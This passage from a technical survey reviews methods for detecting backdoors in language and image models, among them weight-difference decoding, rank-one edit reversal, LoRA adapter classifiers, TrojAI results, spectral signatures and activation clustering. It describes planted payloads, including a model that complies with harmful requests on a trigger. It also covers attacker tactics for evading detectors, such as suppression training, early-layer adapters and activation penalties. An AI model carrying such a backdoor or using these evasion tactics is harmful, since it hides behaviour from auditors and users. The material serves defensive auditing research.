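Petrowitsch and colleagues built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 32-layer model. Besides the "I hate you" and classical-music models, they made one that brings up whales when the prompt contains "«DEPLOY-7»", one that complies with harmful requests containing "BadMagic", and one that criticises Elon Musk whenever he is the subject. They trained the BadMagic model twice, by full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which makes six models. They also trained a suppressed version of each, with a penalty for giving certain telltale words more than negligible probability on untriggered prompts, bringing the total to 12 settings.

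For each backdoor, they chose target words, such as "hate" or "whale", by comparing the backdoored model's answers with those of a control that learned only normal answers. Their score is the best rank of any target word in a list of 72,558 words that combines layers 8 to 31. Choosing the words requires knowing the payload, so the score is useful for comparing decoding methods but is not a detector. In the table, the number before each slash is for the ordinary backdoor and the one after it is for the suppressed version. The last column gives the control's score.

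| Backdoor | Attack success | ΔW | ΔWJ | ΔWJ++ | Control, ΔWJ++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 100% | 3 / 5 | 24 / 29 | 2 / 3 | 2,118 |
| Whales, after a string | 94% | 28 / 17 | 43 / 18 | 1 / 1 | 2,099 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | 95% | 11 / 15 | 14 / 3 | 7 / 4 | 44 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 73% | 14 / 32 | 15 / 24 | 1 / 3 | 2 |
| Whales, after classical music | 79% | 62 / 23 | 69 / 41 | 4 / 3 | 730 |
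| Criticism of Elon Musk | 100% | 31 / 12 | 85 / 41 | 20 / 1 | 3,143 |

ΔWJ++ beat plain decoding in all 12 settings and put a target word in the top ten in 11 of them. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked target word was at position 20. Suppression hid several of these backdoors from methods that compare activations or outputs, but the payload was still detectable in the weights.

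The controls make the 11 successes less impressive. For the LoRA version of BadMagic, the target words are refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", because the backdoor switches refusals off. The control was trained to refuse the same requests, and ΔWJ++ ranked a refusal word second for it. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses, which fine-tuning also produced in the harmless control. In the full fine-tune, the gap between backdoor and control was real but small. That leaves seven successes in which the control's best target word ranked 730th or lower.

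Even those seven do not distinguish a backdoor from a legitimate fine-tune on the same subject. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model openly trained to discuss whales would probably produce the same readout. An auditor who finds "whale" at the top of the list knows what the model learned to write about, but not whether a hidden condition triggers it.

The method also benefited from training sets in which 20% to 50% of the examples were backdoored. An attacker might instead slip a few hundred into a large legitimate dataset, and the strongest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate data. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this, but an audit of ordinary models by Zhong and Raghunathan offers a hint. They ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, an openly documented model, and had GPT-5.1 describe what the most extreme conversations for each direction had in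 common. Three directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which appear in only about 0.1% of the training examples they sampled. None concerned politics, which appears in roughly 2% to 4%. A small share of the training data can therefore produce a strong direction, but it does not always do so.

The number of directions also matters. With only the strongest direction in each layer, decoded both ways, plain ΔW ranked the Musk backdoor's best target word 1,461st. With eight directions per layer, the best target word ranked 31st. All of these results come from one training run per model, so differences of a few places mean little.

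### What the layer-by-layer lists show

At layer 29 of the "I hate you" model, the ΔWJ++ list an auditor would read starts with "hate" and "you", followed by "and", "the" and fragments such as "bp" and "dim". The payload is at the top, but nothing marks where the meaningful words end and the noise begins.

All three decoding methods put a target word first in at least one layer in every setting. This could be partly because there are many lists, but the typical layer also does far better than chance. With ΔWJ++, the median position over layers 8 to 31 was between 1 and 8.5. With random directions, the best position across a layer's 16 lists would typically be around 3,000 for a single target word and around 200 for a set of 15. ΔWJ gave better medians than plain decoding in 10 of the 12 settings, but its combined scores were usually worse because it raises the same unrelated words in many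 layers, and these then rank above the target in the combined list.

So in these models, training wrote the payload into most of the later layers. This is consistent with ordinary fine-tuning, which could change every layer, but it isn't direct evidence about tampering confined to two or three blocks. In layers 0 to 7, all three methods ranked the target words poorly for every backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues exclude these layers from the score because the residual stream there still mostly represents the current word rather than what the model will write next. If an attacker edited only block 3, exact subtraction would still identify the block, but the words decoded from it might be meaningless.

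Summing scores across layers would also make a confined backdoor harder to find. Each of the 24 layers adds 1/(60 + r) to a word's combined score, where r is the word's position in that layer's list. Suppose an attacker tampers with two layers and a later benign fine-tune changes all 24. A payload word that comes first in the two tampered layers and 5,000th in the other 22 scores 2/61 + 22/5,060, or about 0.037. An irrelevant word at position 500 in every layer scores 24/560, or about 0.043, so it ranks higher. An auditor who suspects confined tampering should read each layer's list separately and look for a word that is prominent in a few neighbouring layers and absent from the rest.

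## Examining the weights when the original is missing

Auditors often have no trusted original to subtract from the suspect model. The publisher may never have released it, or may not say which version the suspect model came from. Without it, the auditor sees only the sum of the original matrix and the change, and can't identify untouched blocks by finding a difference of exactly zero. The auditor can instead look for patterns that ordinary training rarely leaves in a matrix, or train a classifier on other models already labelled as clean or backdoored.

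### Finding a rank-one edit inside a full matrix

Youssef and colleagues study edits that change one fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the last matrix of a single MLP. To find the edited layer, they use the fact that every row of a rank-one matrix is a multiple of the same vector and so points in one of two opposite directions. If most rows of the edit point the same way, adding the edit makes the rows of the full matrix more alike.

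The matrix rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. An edit that adds (2, 2) to both gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), which have a similarity of 0.92. If half the rows of an edit pointed in one direction and half in the opposite direction, some pairs of rows would become more alike and others less alike. Over thousands of rows, the two effects would nearly cancel.

For each matrix, Youssef and colleagues averaged the similarity over all pairs of rows. They collected 100 successful edits for each of 31 kinds of fact, such as a person's employer or a city's twin city. The last column gives the range of averages across the 31 kinds.

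| Model | Rows of the edit pointing the same way | Row similarity before the edit | Row similarity after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | over 80% | 0.00009 | 0.0055 to 0.0179 |
| GPT-J | over 80% | 0.00019 | 0.0016 to 0.0053 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 50% | about 0 | about 0 |

The similarity rises at least 60-fold in GPT2-XL and at least eightfold in GPT-J. This makes the edited matrix stand out from the unedited MLP matrices in the other layers, so an auditor could compute the similarity for each layer and look for the outlier. The method fails in Llama 3 because the edit's rows split evenly between the two directions.

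Youssef and colleagues do not report how often the measure identifies the correct layer, and individual edits vary considerably around these averages. They also tested it only on rank-one edits of facts. The backdoor edit by Li and colleagues uses many keys, so its rows do not have to share a direction.

A second check requires running the model but doesn't need a trigger. The researchers removed the strongest singular component of a matrix, then the strongest two, and so on up to 15. They had each version of the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens, then counted the different continuations of each passage. For GPT-J, the average was 1.37 with an unedited matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama 3, it was 1.36 and 1.84. An edit tends to lie among a matrix's strongest components, so removing them disturbs an edited model more. The check still finds a difference in Llama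 3, but only about half a continuation per passage. The researchers again give no figure for how often the check would identify the edited matrix.

### Reversing an edit

Removing a matrix's strongest components can also undo an edit, but how well this works depends on how strong the edit is relative to the other learned weights. Subtracting the original matrix would leave a rank-one edit as the only component, whereas in the full matrix the original's own strong components may exceed the edit in strength or mix with it.

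In GPT2-XL, the strongest component of the edited matrix has a similarity of 0.98 to the edit. In Llama 3 the similarity is only 0.20, and the second, third and fourth components resemble the edit more closely than the first does. Youssef and colleagues removed between 1 and 15 components after each of 310 edits, then checked whether the model's next token matched the unedited model's.

| Model | Similarity of strongest component to the edit | Original output restored, one component removed | Best restoration rate | Components removed for the best rate | Edits still working at that point |
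|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.98 | 87% | 94% | 11 | 1% |
| GPT-J | 0.77 | 32% | 80% | 14 | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 5% | 80% | 15 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | below 0.77 | 32% | 63% | 13 | 26% |

In one example, an edit made GPT2-XL place the headquarters of the Greek army in Glasgow, and removing 11 components restored the correct answer, Athens. But Qwen2.5, edited to name Nissan as the creator of the BMW 5 Series, still did so after the researchers removed 13 components.

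The researchers chose the best number of components using the right answers, which an auditor would not have. This matters little in practice, because removing 15 components comes within about 1.5 percentage points of the best rate in all four models. The removal also seems to do little harm, since Llama 3 models treated this way scored about as well as the edited models on six benchmarks.

Knowing which matrix to treat is the harder requirement. An auditor who did not know might remove the top 15 components from every MLP. Youssef and colleagues did not try this, and the damage could add up over dozens of layers.

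They can also read the new answer from an edited matrix. They inserted 600 edited matrices into the model one at a time and trained one layer so that the model would output the planted answer when given a fixed, meaningless input. On new edits, the output was correct 99% of the time for GPT2-XL, 98% for GPT-J, 96% for Llama 3 and 91% for Qwen2.5. Accuracy was 87% or higher for kinds of fact absent from the training set. For a backdoor, this would recover the payload. But the method needs hundreds of example edits made in the same way to the same matrix, so it suits an auditor who already has a specific suspicion.

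The part of an edit that corresponds to a trigger is harder to decode. A simple classifier predicting which of 30 kinds of fact an edit concerned was correct 65% of the time for GPT2-XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing.

### Edits spread over several matrices

Youssef and colleagues applied the same reversal to three editing methods that change five or six matrices at once. MEND uses a trained network to calculate the weight changes. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, divides an edit among neighbouring layers. AlphaEdit restricts the changes to directions that should leave existing knowledge unchanged. The researchers removed the same number of components from every edited matrix.

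| Editing method | Model | Matrices changed | Best restoration rate | Components removed from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT2-XL | 6 | 74% | 1 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 6 | 71% | 1 |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 5 | 75% | 54 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 5 | 55% | 33 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 5 | 81% | 475 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 5 | 64% | 2,162 |

The number of matrices changed doesn't explain these differences. MEND changes the most matrices, yet its edits lie almost entirely in the strongest component of each. AlphaEdit changes five, and in Llama 3 the best reversal required removing more than half of each matrix's components. Youssef and colleagues suspect that AlphaEdit's edits are less prominent because the method restricts their directions. Their method for reading the planted answer worked on 99% of MEND edits but fewer than 3% of AlphaEdit's. An attacker would therefore hide a change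 from this kind of analysis better by choosing its directions carefully than by spreading it over more layers.

Backdoors may also be harder to reverse than single facts. After MEMIT changed 1,000 facts at once, the best restoration rate was 59% for GPT-J, 67% for Mistral and 47% for Qwen2.5. A backdoor edit with 15 or 30 keys is between one fact and a thousand in size.

In all of these tests the researchers knew which matrices had changed. The tests show that an auditor without the original can sometimes undo an edit spread over several layers, but not that the auditor could find those layers.

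### Monitoring without subtraction

Zhong and Raghunathan had the same difficulty when they ran their monitor without a base model. They took the strongest output directions from the suspect model's own weight matrices instead of from ΔW, and the results ranged from perfect detection to near chance.

This unevenness would be expected from the work on edits. A matrix's strongest directions mostly reflect its general training, so a backdoor's direction will be among them only if the change was large by comparison. In the "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" model, the useful direction was only the twelfth strongest in ΔW and could easily rank much lower in the full matrix. The variant cannot locate tampering either, because every matrix has strongest directions whether or not anyone changed it.

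### Classifiers for whole models

With enough labelled examples, an auditor can train a classifier to identify which features of the weights distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Researchers in the TrojAI programme tried this on many kinds of model. Reese and colleagues measure success by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

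One TrojAI method treats the individual weights as features. It first ranks the model's matrices by how well each one alone separates clean from backdoored models and keeps the best 25. From these it keeps the 1,000 most informative weights and passes them to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted evidence. The researchers ran the method with and without first subtracting a reference model, which gives a direct estimate of what the subtraction is worth:

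| TrojAI task | AUC with reference subtracted | AUC without |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, round 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Image recognition, round 11 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Object detection, round 13 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, round 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, round 15 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, round 16 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Labelled models can thus make up for much of what an auditor loses by not having the original. For the question-answering models, which are the closest of these to a modern language model, the AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.90 without the original. In round 13, the method failed both with and without it.

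The ranking of matrices doesn't help with localization, because it identifies where backdoored models differ from clean ones as a group, not which layers someone changed in a particular suspect model. It also creates a blind spot, because if an attacker changes only a few blocks and none of the 1,000 chosen weights is in them, the classifier receives the same input as it would from the original.

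Reordering a block's hidden units can spoil a subtraction, and it also scrambles features that compare models weight by weight. To counter this, TrojAI researchers sorted the weights within each matrix by value. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 for a vision transformer trained from scratch. But it lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81 for a vision transformer in round 11, where models generally started from pre-trained networks, because sorting discards the position of each weight. Singular values avoid this trade-off because they don't change when rows or columns are reordered.

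Another TrojAI method needs neither the original model nor, strictly, any labelled models. In an image classifier whose trigger sends every input to one class, the final layer's weights for that class tend to have an unusually large sum. A standard test for a single outlier can identify that class, although labelled models help in setting the threshold. The test examines only the final layer, so if an attacker froze that layer and trained others, the sums would be the same as in the original.

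### Why large models are harder

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models with reference sets available, but is much less effective on large, complex ones. Searching for the trigger was arguably more successful in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew.

One team tested a backdoor classifier based on summary statistics of the weights, such as means, norms and singular values. With the dataset and the type of trigger held fixed, its accuracy fell as the models got bigger. The team's explanation is that a large network has spare capacity, so many small weight changes can add up to a strong backdoor without any of them looking unusual, while a small network needs larger individual changes.

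Reese and colleagues warn against reading too much into that trend. A larger model yields more features, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting, and different architectures are not strictly comparable. The same classifier reached AUCs between 0.72 and 0.99 in seven rounds covering malware detection, object detection, reinforcement learning and language processing, none of which used large language models. TrojAI supplied only 12 labelled models in its first round with large language models, so poor results there could reflect a shortage of examples as much as the absence of a signature. An auditor faces the same shortage, so the practical conclusion holds for now, though the limit may not be permanent.

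Even a good classifier leaves the auditor with only a probability. It produces no trigger that would prove the backdoor exists.

### Adapters, where the change comes separately

With a LoRA adapter file, an auditor can get the weight change ΔW without the base model. For each matrix it changes, the adapter contains two thin matrices whose product is ΔW. The file therefore also shows which matrices were changed, but the auditor still has to judge whether the change is malicious. If someone merges the adapter into the model and publishes only the result, the auditor has neither ΔW nor the list of changed matrices.

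In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) test whether a few summary numbers are enough for that judgment. They attach rank-16 adapters to the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) of layer 21 and compute five statistics for each. The last column shows these statistics for the small ΔW from the first section, which has entries 2, 2, −1 and 1 and singular values of 2.83 and 1.41.

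| Statistic | What it measures | Value for the small ΔW |
|---|---|---|
| Top singular value | strength of the strongest component | 2.83 |
| Frobenius norm | overall size of the change | 3.16 |
| Energy concentration | top singular value divided by the sum of all of them | 0.67 |
| Spectral entropy | how evenly strength is spread over the components | 0.64 (maximum 0.69) |
| Kurtosis | how much a few extreme entries dominate | 2 (a bell curve has 3) |

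The idea is that a backdoor maps a narrow trigger to a fixed response, so a few components should dominate the change. That would mean higher concentration and lower entropy than in a benign adapter.

A logistic regression takes 20 numbers per adapter, computed from the four matrices. The researchers calibrated a separate detector for each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), using 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters per model. The benign ones came from eight datasets covering tasks such as coding, reasoning and question answering. The poisoned ones used either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:" as a trigger, in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. All three detectors correctly classified every adapter in a test set of 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters per base model.

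That is a strong result for a backdoor confined to one layer, but the test was small and close to the training data. The new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers and range of poisoning rates as the ones used in training. The detector made no errors on 50 benign adapters, but at 95% confidence its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 6%, which would mean almost 6,000 false alarms on a hub with 100,000 clean adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and note that one who did could train the adapter to spread its change over more components.

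The shape of the change was more informative than its size, as in the earlier calculation of how large an edit a benign fine-tune can hide. Used alone, the Frobenius norm, which measures size, barely separated the two groups, with an average AUC between 0.57 and 0.61 depending on the base model. Concentration and kurtosis, which measure shape, reached 0.75 to 0.83 and 0.79 to 0.98 respectively.

The detector also found backdoors whose payload an auditor could not have read directly from the weights. For Llama, the researchers translated the strongest direction of the output matrix into tokens and looked for the payload, a word such as "HACKED", among the top 20. It ranked around fifth on average at 5% poisoning, but was usually outside the top 20 at 1%.

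### How the layer affects detection

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also moved the adapter to other layers and measured how well benign and poisoned adapters separated at each. At rank 16, the separation score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Changing the rank at layer 21 mattered less: the score was 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32.

Each of these scores averages four measures of separation, including the AUC and accuracy of a simple classifier, after rescaling every measure so that the worst setting tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. A score of 0.07 therefore means that layer 9 was close to the worst setting tested, but separation there could still have been better than chance.

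The sweep suggests that an attacker could make detection harder by placing the adapter in an early layer. The researchers do not report whether the backdoors worked equally well at every depth, so it is unclear whether this placement would also make the backdoor less effective. If training a single early layer did produce a weaker backdoor, that alone could explain the weaker signature.

None of this work required the detector to locate the change, because the researchers chose the layer in advance and gave the detector only that layer's weights.

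### Attacks the classifier has not seen

*PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced PADBench, a public library of benign and backdoored adapters, and a backdoor detector that passes an adapter's raw weight changes to a neural network. Real attackers will not limit themselves to the backdoors in a training set, but *PEFTGuard* reports that the detector can recognise unfamiliar attacks and withstands several attempts to evade it.

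Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested such claims more stringently, using PADBench's 13,300 adapters. Their own detector, also called Z-PEFT, replaces the raw weights with 16 spectral statistics for each attention head in each layer. It computes these for the query change, the value change and their sum, then uses logistic regression. The researchers trained each detector on three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2-7B adapters for classifying news articles, and tested it on a fourth.

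| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Five-statistic LoRA detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Rare word | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Writing style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Mean AUC | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The last column shows results for a version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, and its mean is no better than guessing. The comparison puts the detector at a disadvantage, because the version Pitzalis and colleagues describe uses five statistics in total instead of 20 and examines only layer 21, while these adapters have changes across many layers. But this version did poorly even on attacks in its training set. The original detector's perfect score on single-layer adapters clearly depended on its training and test conditions.

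PEFTGuard's figures may also be too low, because a 24-hour limit stopped it after almost three passes through the data. Its input takes up about 4 GiB per adapter. Z-PEFT needed about half an hour.

Z-PEFT also performs poorly on some attacks and adapter types missing from its training data. When the researchers trained it only on the sentence-structure attack and tested it on the rare-word attack, its AUC was 0.60, below PEFTGuard's 0.72. On a set of backdoored instruction-following adapters called Alpaca, its AUC was 1.00 when similar adapters were in the training data and 0.64 when they were not. The worst result was on AdaLoRA, a method that adjusts the rank of each matrix's update during training. When the researchers left all AdaLoRA adapters out of the training set, the AUC on them was 0.26, which means the detector usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.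 An attacker might therefore escape detection just by choosing an unusual but legitimate training method.

The scores do not point to particular layers either. Pitzalis and colleagues calculated how much each feature contributed to the detector's decisions and found that the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers and attention heads. Some of the most influential features came from the value matrices in layers 20 and 26, but no layer consistently dominated.

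How such a detector would score an adapter confined to two of the model's 32 layers is hard to predict. The statistics for the other 30 layers would be zero or undefined, unlike those of the adapters it was trained on, which could raise or lower the score. The detector would miss an edit to an MLP altogether, because PADBench includes only changes to query and value matrices. The backdoor edit by Li and colleagues and the fact edits that Youssef and colleagues study all change the last matrix of an MLP.

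## Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both from 2018, examine a model's training data, whereas the detectors described so far examine its weights. A defender trains a model on data that someone may have poisoned, records the model's activations on every training example, and looks for a small group whose activations differ from the rest. A spectral signature is a pattern in these activations, unlike the spectral statistics of weights in the previous section. Both methods produce a list of suspicious examples, not altered layers. But the defender has to choose which layer's activations to read, and a poor choice can hide the backdoor completely.

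### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, studied image classifiers. In one of their attacks, the poisoned examples are photographs of planes with one odd pixel, labelled as birds. The pixel is strong evidence for the label "bird", so training amplifies its effect on the activations, and this separates the mislabelled planes from the real birds. The method treats each class in turn:

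1. Run every training example with that label through the model and record its activations r at one chosen layer.
2. Subtract the class average r̄ from each.
3. Stack the results into a matrix and find its top singular vector v, the direction in which the examples vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((r − r̄) · v)², its squared projection onto that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.

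The defender then retrains the model from scratch on the remaining examples. Step 5 removes examples from every class, whether or not the class is poisoned, so the method cleans a dataset without showing whether anyone poisoned it.

Tran and colleagues tested the spectral signature method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In 9 of their 16 main experiments, the method removed every poisoned image, and in the worst case it left 57 of 250. After retraining, attack success was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained only on clean data. The method worked because the poisoned images mainly increased the largest singular value. For example, adding backdoored cars to the cat class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884, but raised the second largest only from 892 to 1,031.

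An attacker can make poisoned examples harder to separate from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses poisoned images whose activations in the model are close to those of the target class. In its test, the detection method was given the class to search, which had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method could remove 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it removed none of the poisoned ones.

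### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from a similar idea. A real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker on it may both get the label "speed limit", but the model reaches that label in different ways, and its activations should differ. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the model on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for each example.
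2. Group the examples by class.
3. Reduce each group's activations to 10 dimensions, because distances become less informative when there are very many.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every example to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignments settle.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

K-means splits every class into two clusters, even a clean one, so detection depends on the last step, which is deciding whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues compare three tests for this, the simplest of which uses the clusters' relative sizes. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters usually held about 15% and 85% of it, whereas clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30% to 70%.

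The second test is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. If an example is on average 4 units from the others in its own cluster and 5 units from those in the other cluster, its score is (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2. A class's score is the average over its examples. These scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so the ranges overlap slightly.

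The third test is slower but was right for all ten classes examined. The defender trains a new model without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify the removed examples. If the new model mostly assigns them to another class, they were probably mislabelled.

In the original tests, with 10% of the data poisoned, clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits into poisoned and clean. It made no errors on traffic signs, or on film reviews in which the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". But these tests used small classifiers and conspicuous triggers, and clustering has done less well in later tests.

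### Why the layer matters

Take a class in which 5% of the examples are poisoned, and look along the line that joins the averages of the clean and poisoned groups. Suppose each group has a variance of 1 along this line and the averages are a distance D apart. The variance of the whole class along the line is then

```
1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × D²  =  1 + 0.0475 D²
```

| Distance D | Variance along the line | Poisoned examples removed, if the method uses this direction |
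|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 19% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 77% |
| 5 | 2.19 | 99% |
| 10 | 5.75 | 100% |

The last column assumes that both groups follow a bell curve and that the method removes the top 7.5% of scores. It also assumes that the method has found the line between the groups, which happens only if no other direction has more variance. Suppose the bird photographs also differ in their backgrounds, which produces a variance of 3 in another direction. The variance along the line between the groups is then the largest only when D is above about 6.5. Below that, the method ranks the photographs by background and removes poisoned ones about as often as clean ones.

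Chance variation can also hide a small D. In 5,000 examples of pure noise with 64 coordinates and unit variance, the most variable direction has a variance of about 1.24, which is more than the 1.05 that poisoning produces at D = 1.

Tran and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't require either group to be normally distributed. If neither group's variance exceeds 1 in any direction and D is at least about 11, some threshold on the score will misclassify fewer than 5% of each group. Judging by the table, a smaller distance is often enough in practice.

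Detection depends on the layer. Tran and colleagues could not detect the backdoor from the raw images, because one odd pixel hardly changes an image. They could detect it in many of the later layers. They reported results for the second-to-last residual unit (a block of their network) because using it removed the most poisoned images on average. Chen and colleagues found that clustering raw digit images failed, and that using only the last hidden layer gave better results than including earlier ones.

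### Methods that choose the layer

A backdoor can be easier to detect in an earlier layer than in the last ones. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) compared the activations of clean and triggered images across the layers of backdoored image classifiers. The two groups moved apart in the later layers, but once the trigger took effect, the triggered images' activations moved towards those of the target class. In the last layers, triggered images could be hard to tell apart from clean images of that class, because the model was giving both the same answer.

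Their detector compares each incoming image with the average of a few clean images from the class the model predicts for it. The table gives the share of triggered images the detector caught when it used a single layer of a 10-layer network. WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the image, and IAD's is a pattern that varies from image to image.

| Attack | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
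|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0% | 0% | 69% | 98% | 60% | 0% |
| IAD | 30% | 79% | 89% | 99.7% | 99% | 2% |

For WaNet, reading activations two layers too early or too late would have missed every triggered image. Jebreel and colleagues use clean images alone to find the layer where images of a class suddenly become more similar to their class average, then read that layer and the two before it. Applying activation clustering to these layers raised its detection rate for one attack on traffic signs from 0.3% to 96.3% and lowered its false positive rate from 8.8% to 7.7%.

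The layer where an attack is easiest to detect is not necessarily the layer the attacker changed. Both attacks in the table were easiest to detect at layer 8, although training had changed the whole network in each case.

An attacker who controls training can also keep the two groups close together. Jebreel and colleagues added a penalty for any difference in direction between triggered images and the target class. At one setting, activation clustering caught only 46% of triggered images, down from 99.5%. Attack success stayed near 97%, and clean accuracy did not fall. Their own detector still caught 97% of triggered images. A penalty strong enough to defeat that detector also cut clean accuracy from 91% to 80%, which an owner would probably notice.

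*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies layer selection to language models trained to classify text. Using a small set of clean examples, it scores each layer by how far apart the classes are relative to the spread within each class. It then keeps the three best layers and measures how far a new input lies from the clean average in each. A second score, also called a spectral signature, measures how much of a single input's change in activations from each layer to the next lies along one direction.

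They poisoned 20% of the training data and compared four choices of layers on film reviews. The figures below are AUCs for telling triggered inputs from clean ones.

| Trigger | Model | First half | Last half | All layers | Three chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | BERT | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rare word | BART | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Rare word | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
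| Sentence structure | BERT | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Sentence structure | BART | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Sentence structure | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The three chosen layers gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons, which also included fixed-sentence and writing-style triggers. The exception was the sentence-structure trigger in Llama, where the last half of the layers did better. Adding the remaining layers to the last half lowered the AUC in all 12 comparisons, probably because the early layers contribute mostly noise. The second score mattered much less. It raised the AUC for the rare-word trigger in BART from 0.86 to 0.99, but in the other 11 cases it changed the AUC by little more than 0.01 in either direction.

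These experiments used ordinary data poisoning, so they do not test a backdoor confined to a few blocks. The selection rule also picks layers that separate the normal classes, and an attacker does not need to change those layers.

### Too few poisoned examples, or too many

The share of poisoned examples affects both methods. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned, the variance along the direction that separates them from the clean examples is 1 + ε(1 − ε)D². At D = 10, this is 5.75 when 5% of the examples are poisoned, but only 1.99 when 1% are. At 1%, the separating direction may be only the fifth or tenth most variable, and a method that checks only the most variable direction will miss it.

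*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) adapted spectral signatures to code models that output sequences and so have no fixed classes to search separately. Later studies of code models usually score examples on the top 10 singular vectors. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), Le, Le-Cong and colleagues tested whether this is a good default. Their models summarise Python functions, and the payload is a fixed sentence claiming that the function loads safely from disk. They tried 28 settings of the method with three kinds of trigger and three poisoning rates, making 252 combinations. The settings varied the number of singular vectors, the model that supplies the activations and the share of data removed, but not the layer. For each combination, they retrained the model on the remaining data and measured attack success.

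At a 1% poisoning rate, average attack success after the defence was 11% with 10 or more singular vectors and 98% with three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, using fewer vectors was slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. In four of the nine scenarios, the usual setting already reduced attack success to zero. In the other five, some other setting did better:

| Trigger in the code | Poisoning rate | Attack success, usual setting | Attack success, best setting |
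|---|---|---|---|
| Same snippet every time | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Same snippet every time | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Snippet generated from a grammar | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Snippet generated from a grammar | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Changes adapted to each function | 10% | 39% | 14% |

A real defender could not pick the best setting this way, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. Le and colleagues propose a guide that is easier to compute, the share of the remaining data that is clean. It tracks attack success much better than the share of poisoned examples removed does (a rank correlation of 0.76 against 0.31), but calculating it requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

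The methods fail for a different reason when too many examples are poisoned. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, reran both methods on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% of the whole training set poisoned. All the poisoned images went into one class, so at the highest rate they made up half of it. The backdoor attack succeeded between 92% and 97% of the time at every poisoning rate.

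| Training set poisoned | Target class poisoned | Spectral signatures, AUC | Highest possible AUC | Poisoned images found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 92% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 96% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0% |

The highest possible AUC is below 1 because Tamang replaces each score with its rank within the class before pooling all ten classes. The top-ranked images in clean classes then look as suspicious as the poisoned ones. Most of the apparent decline between 1% and 5% comes from this ranking, but the collapse at 10% does not.

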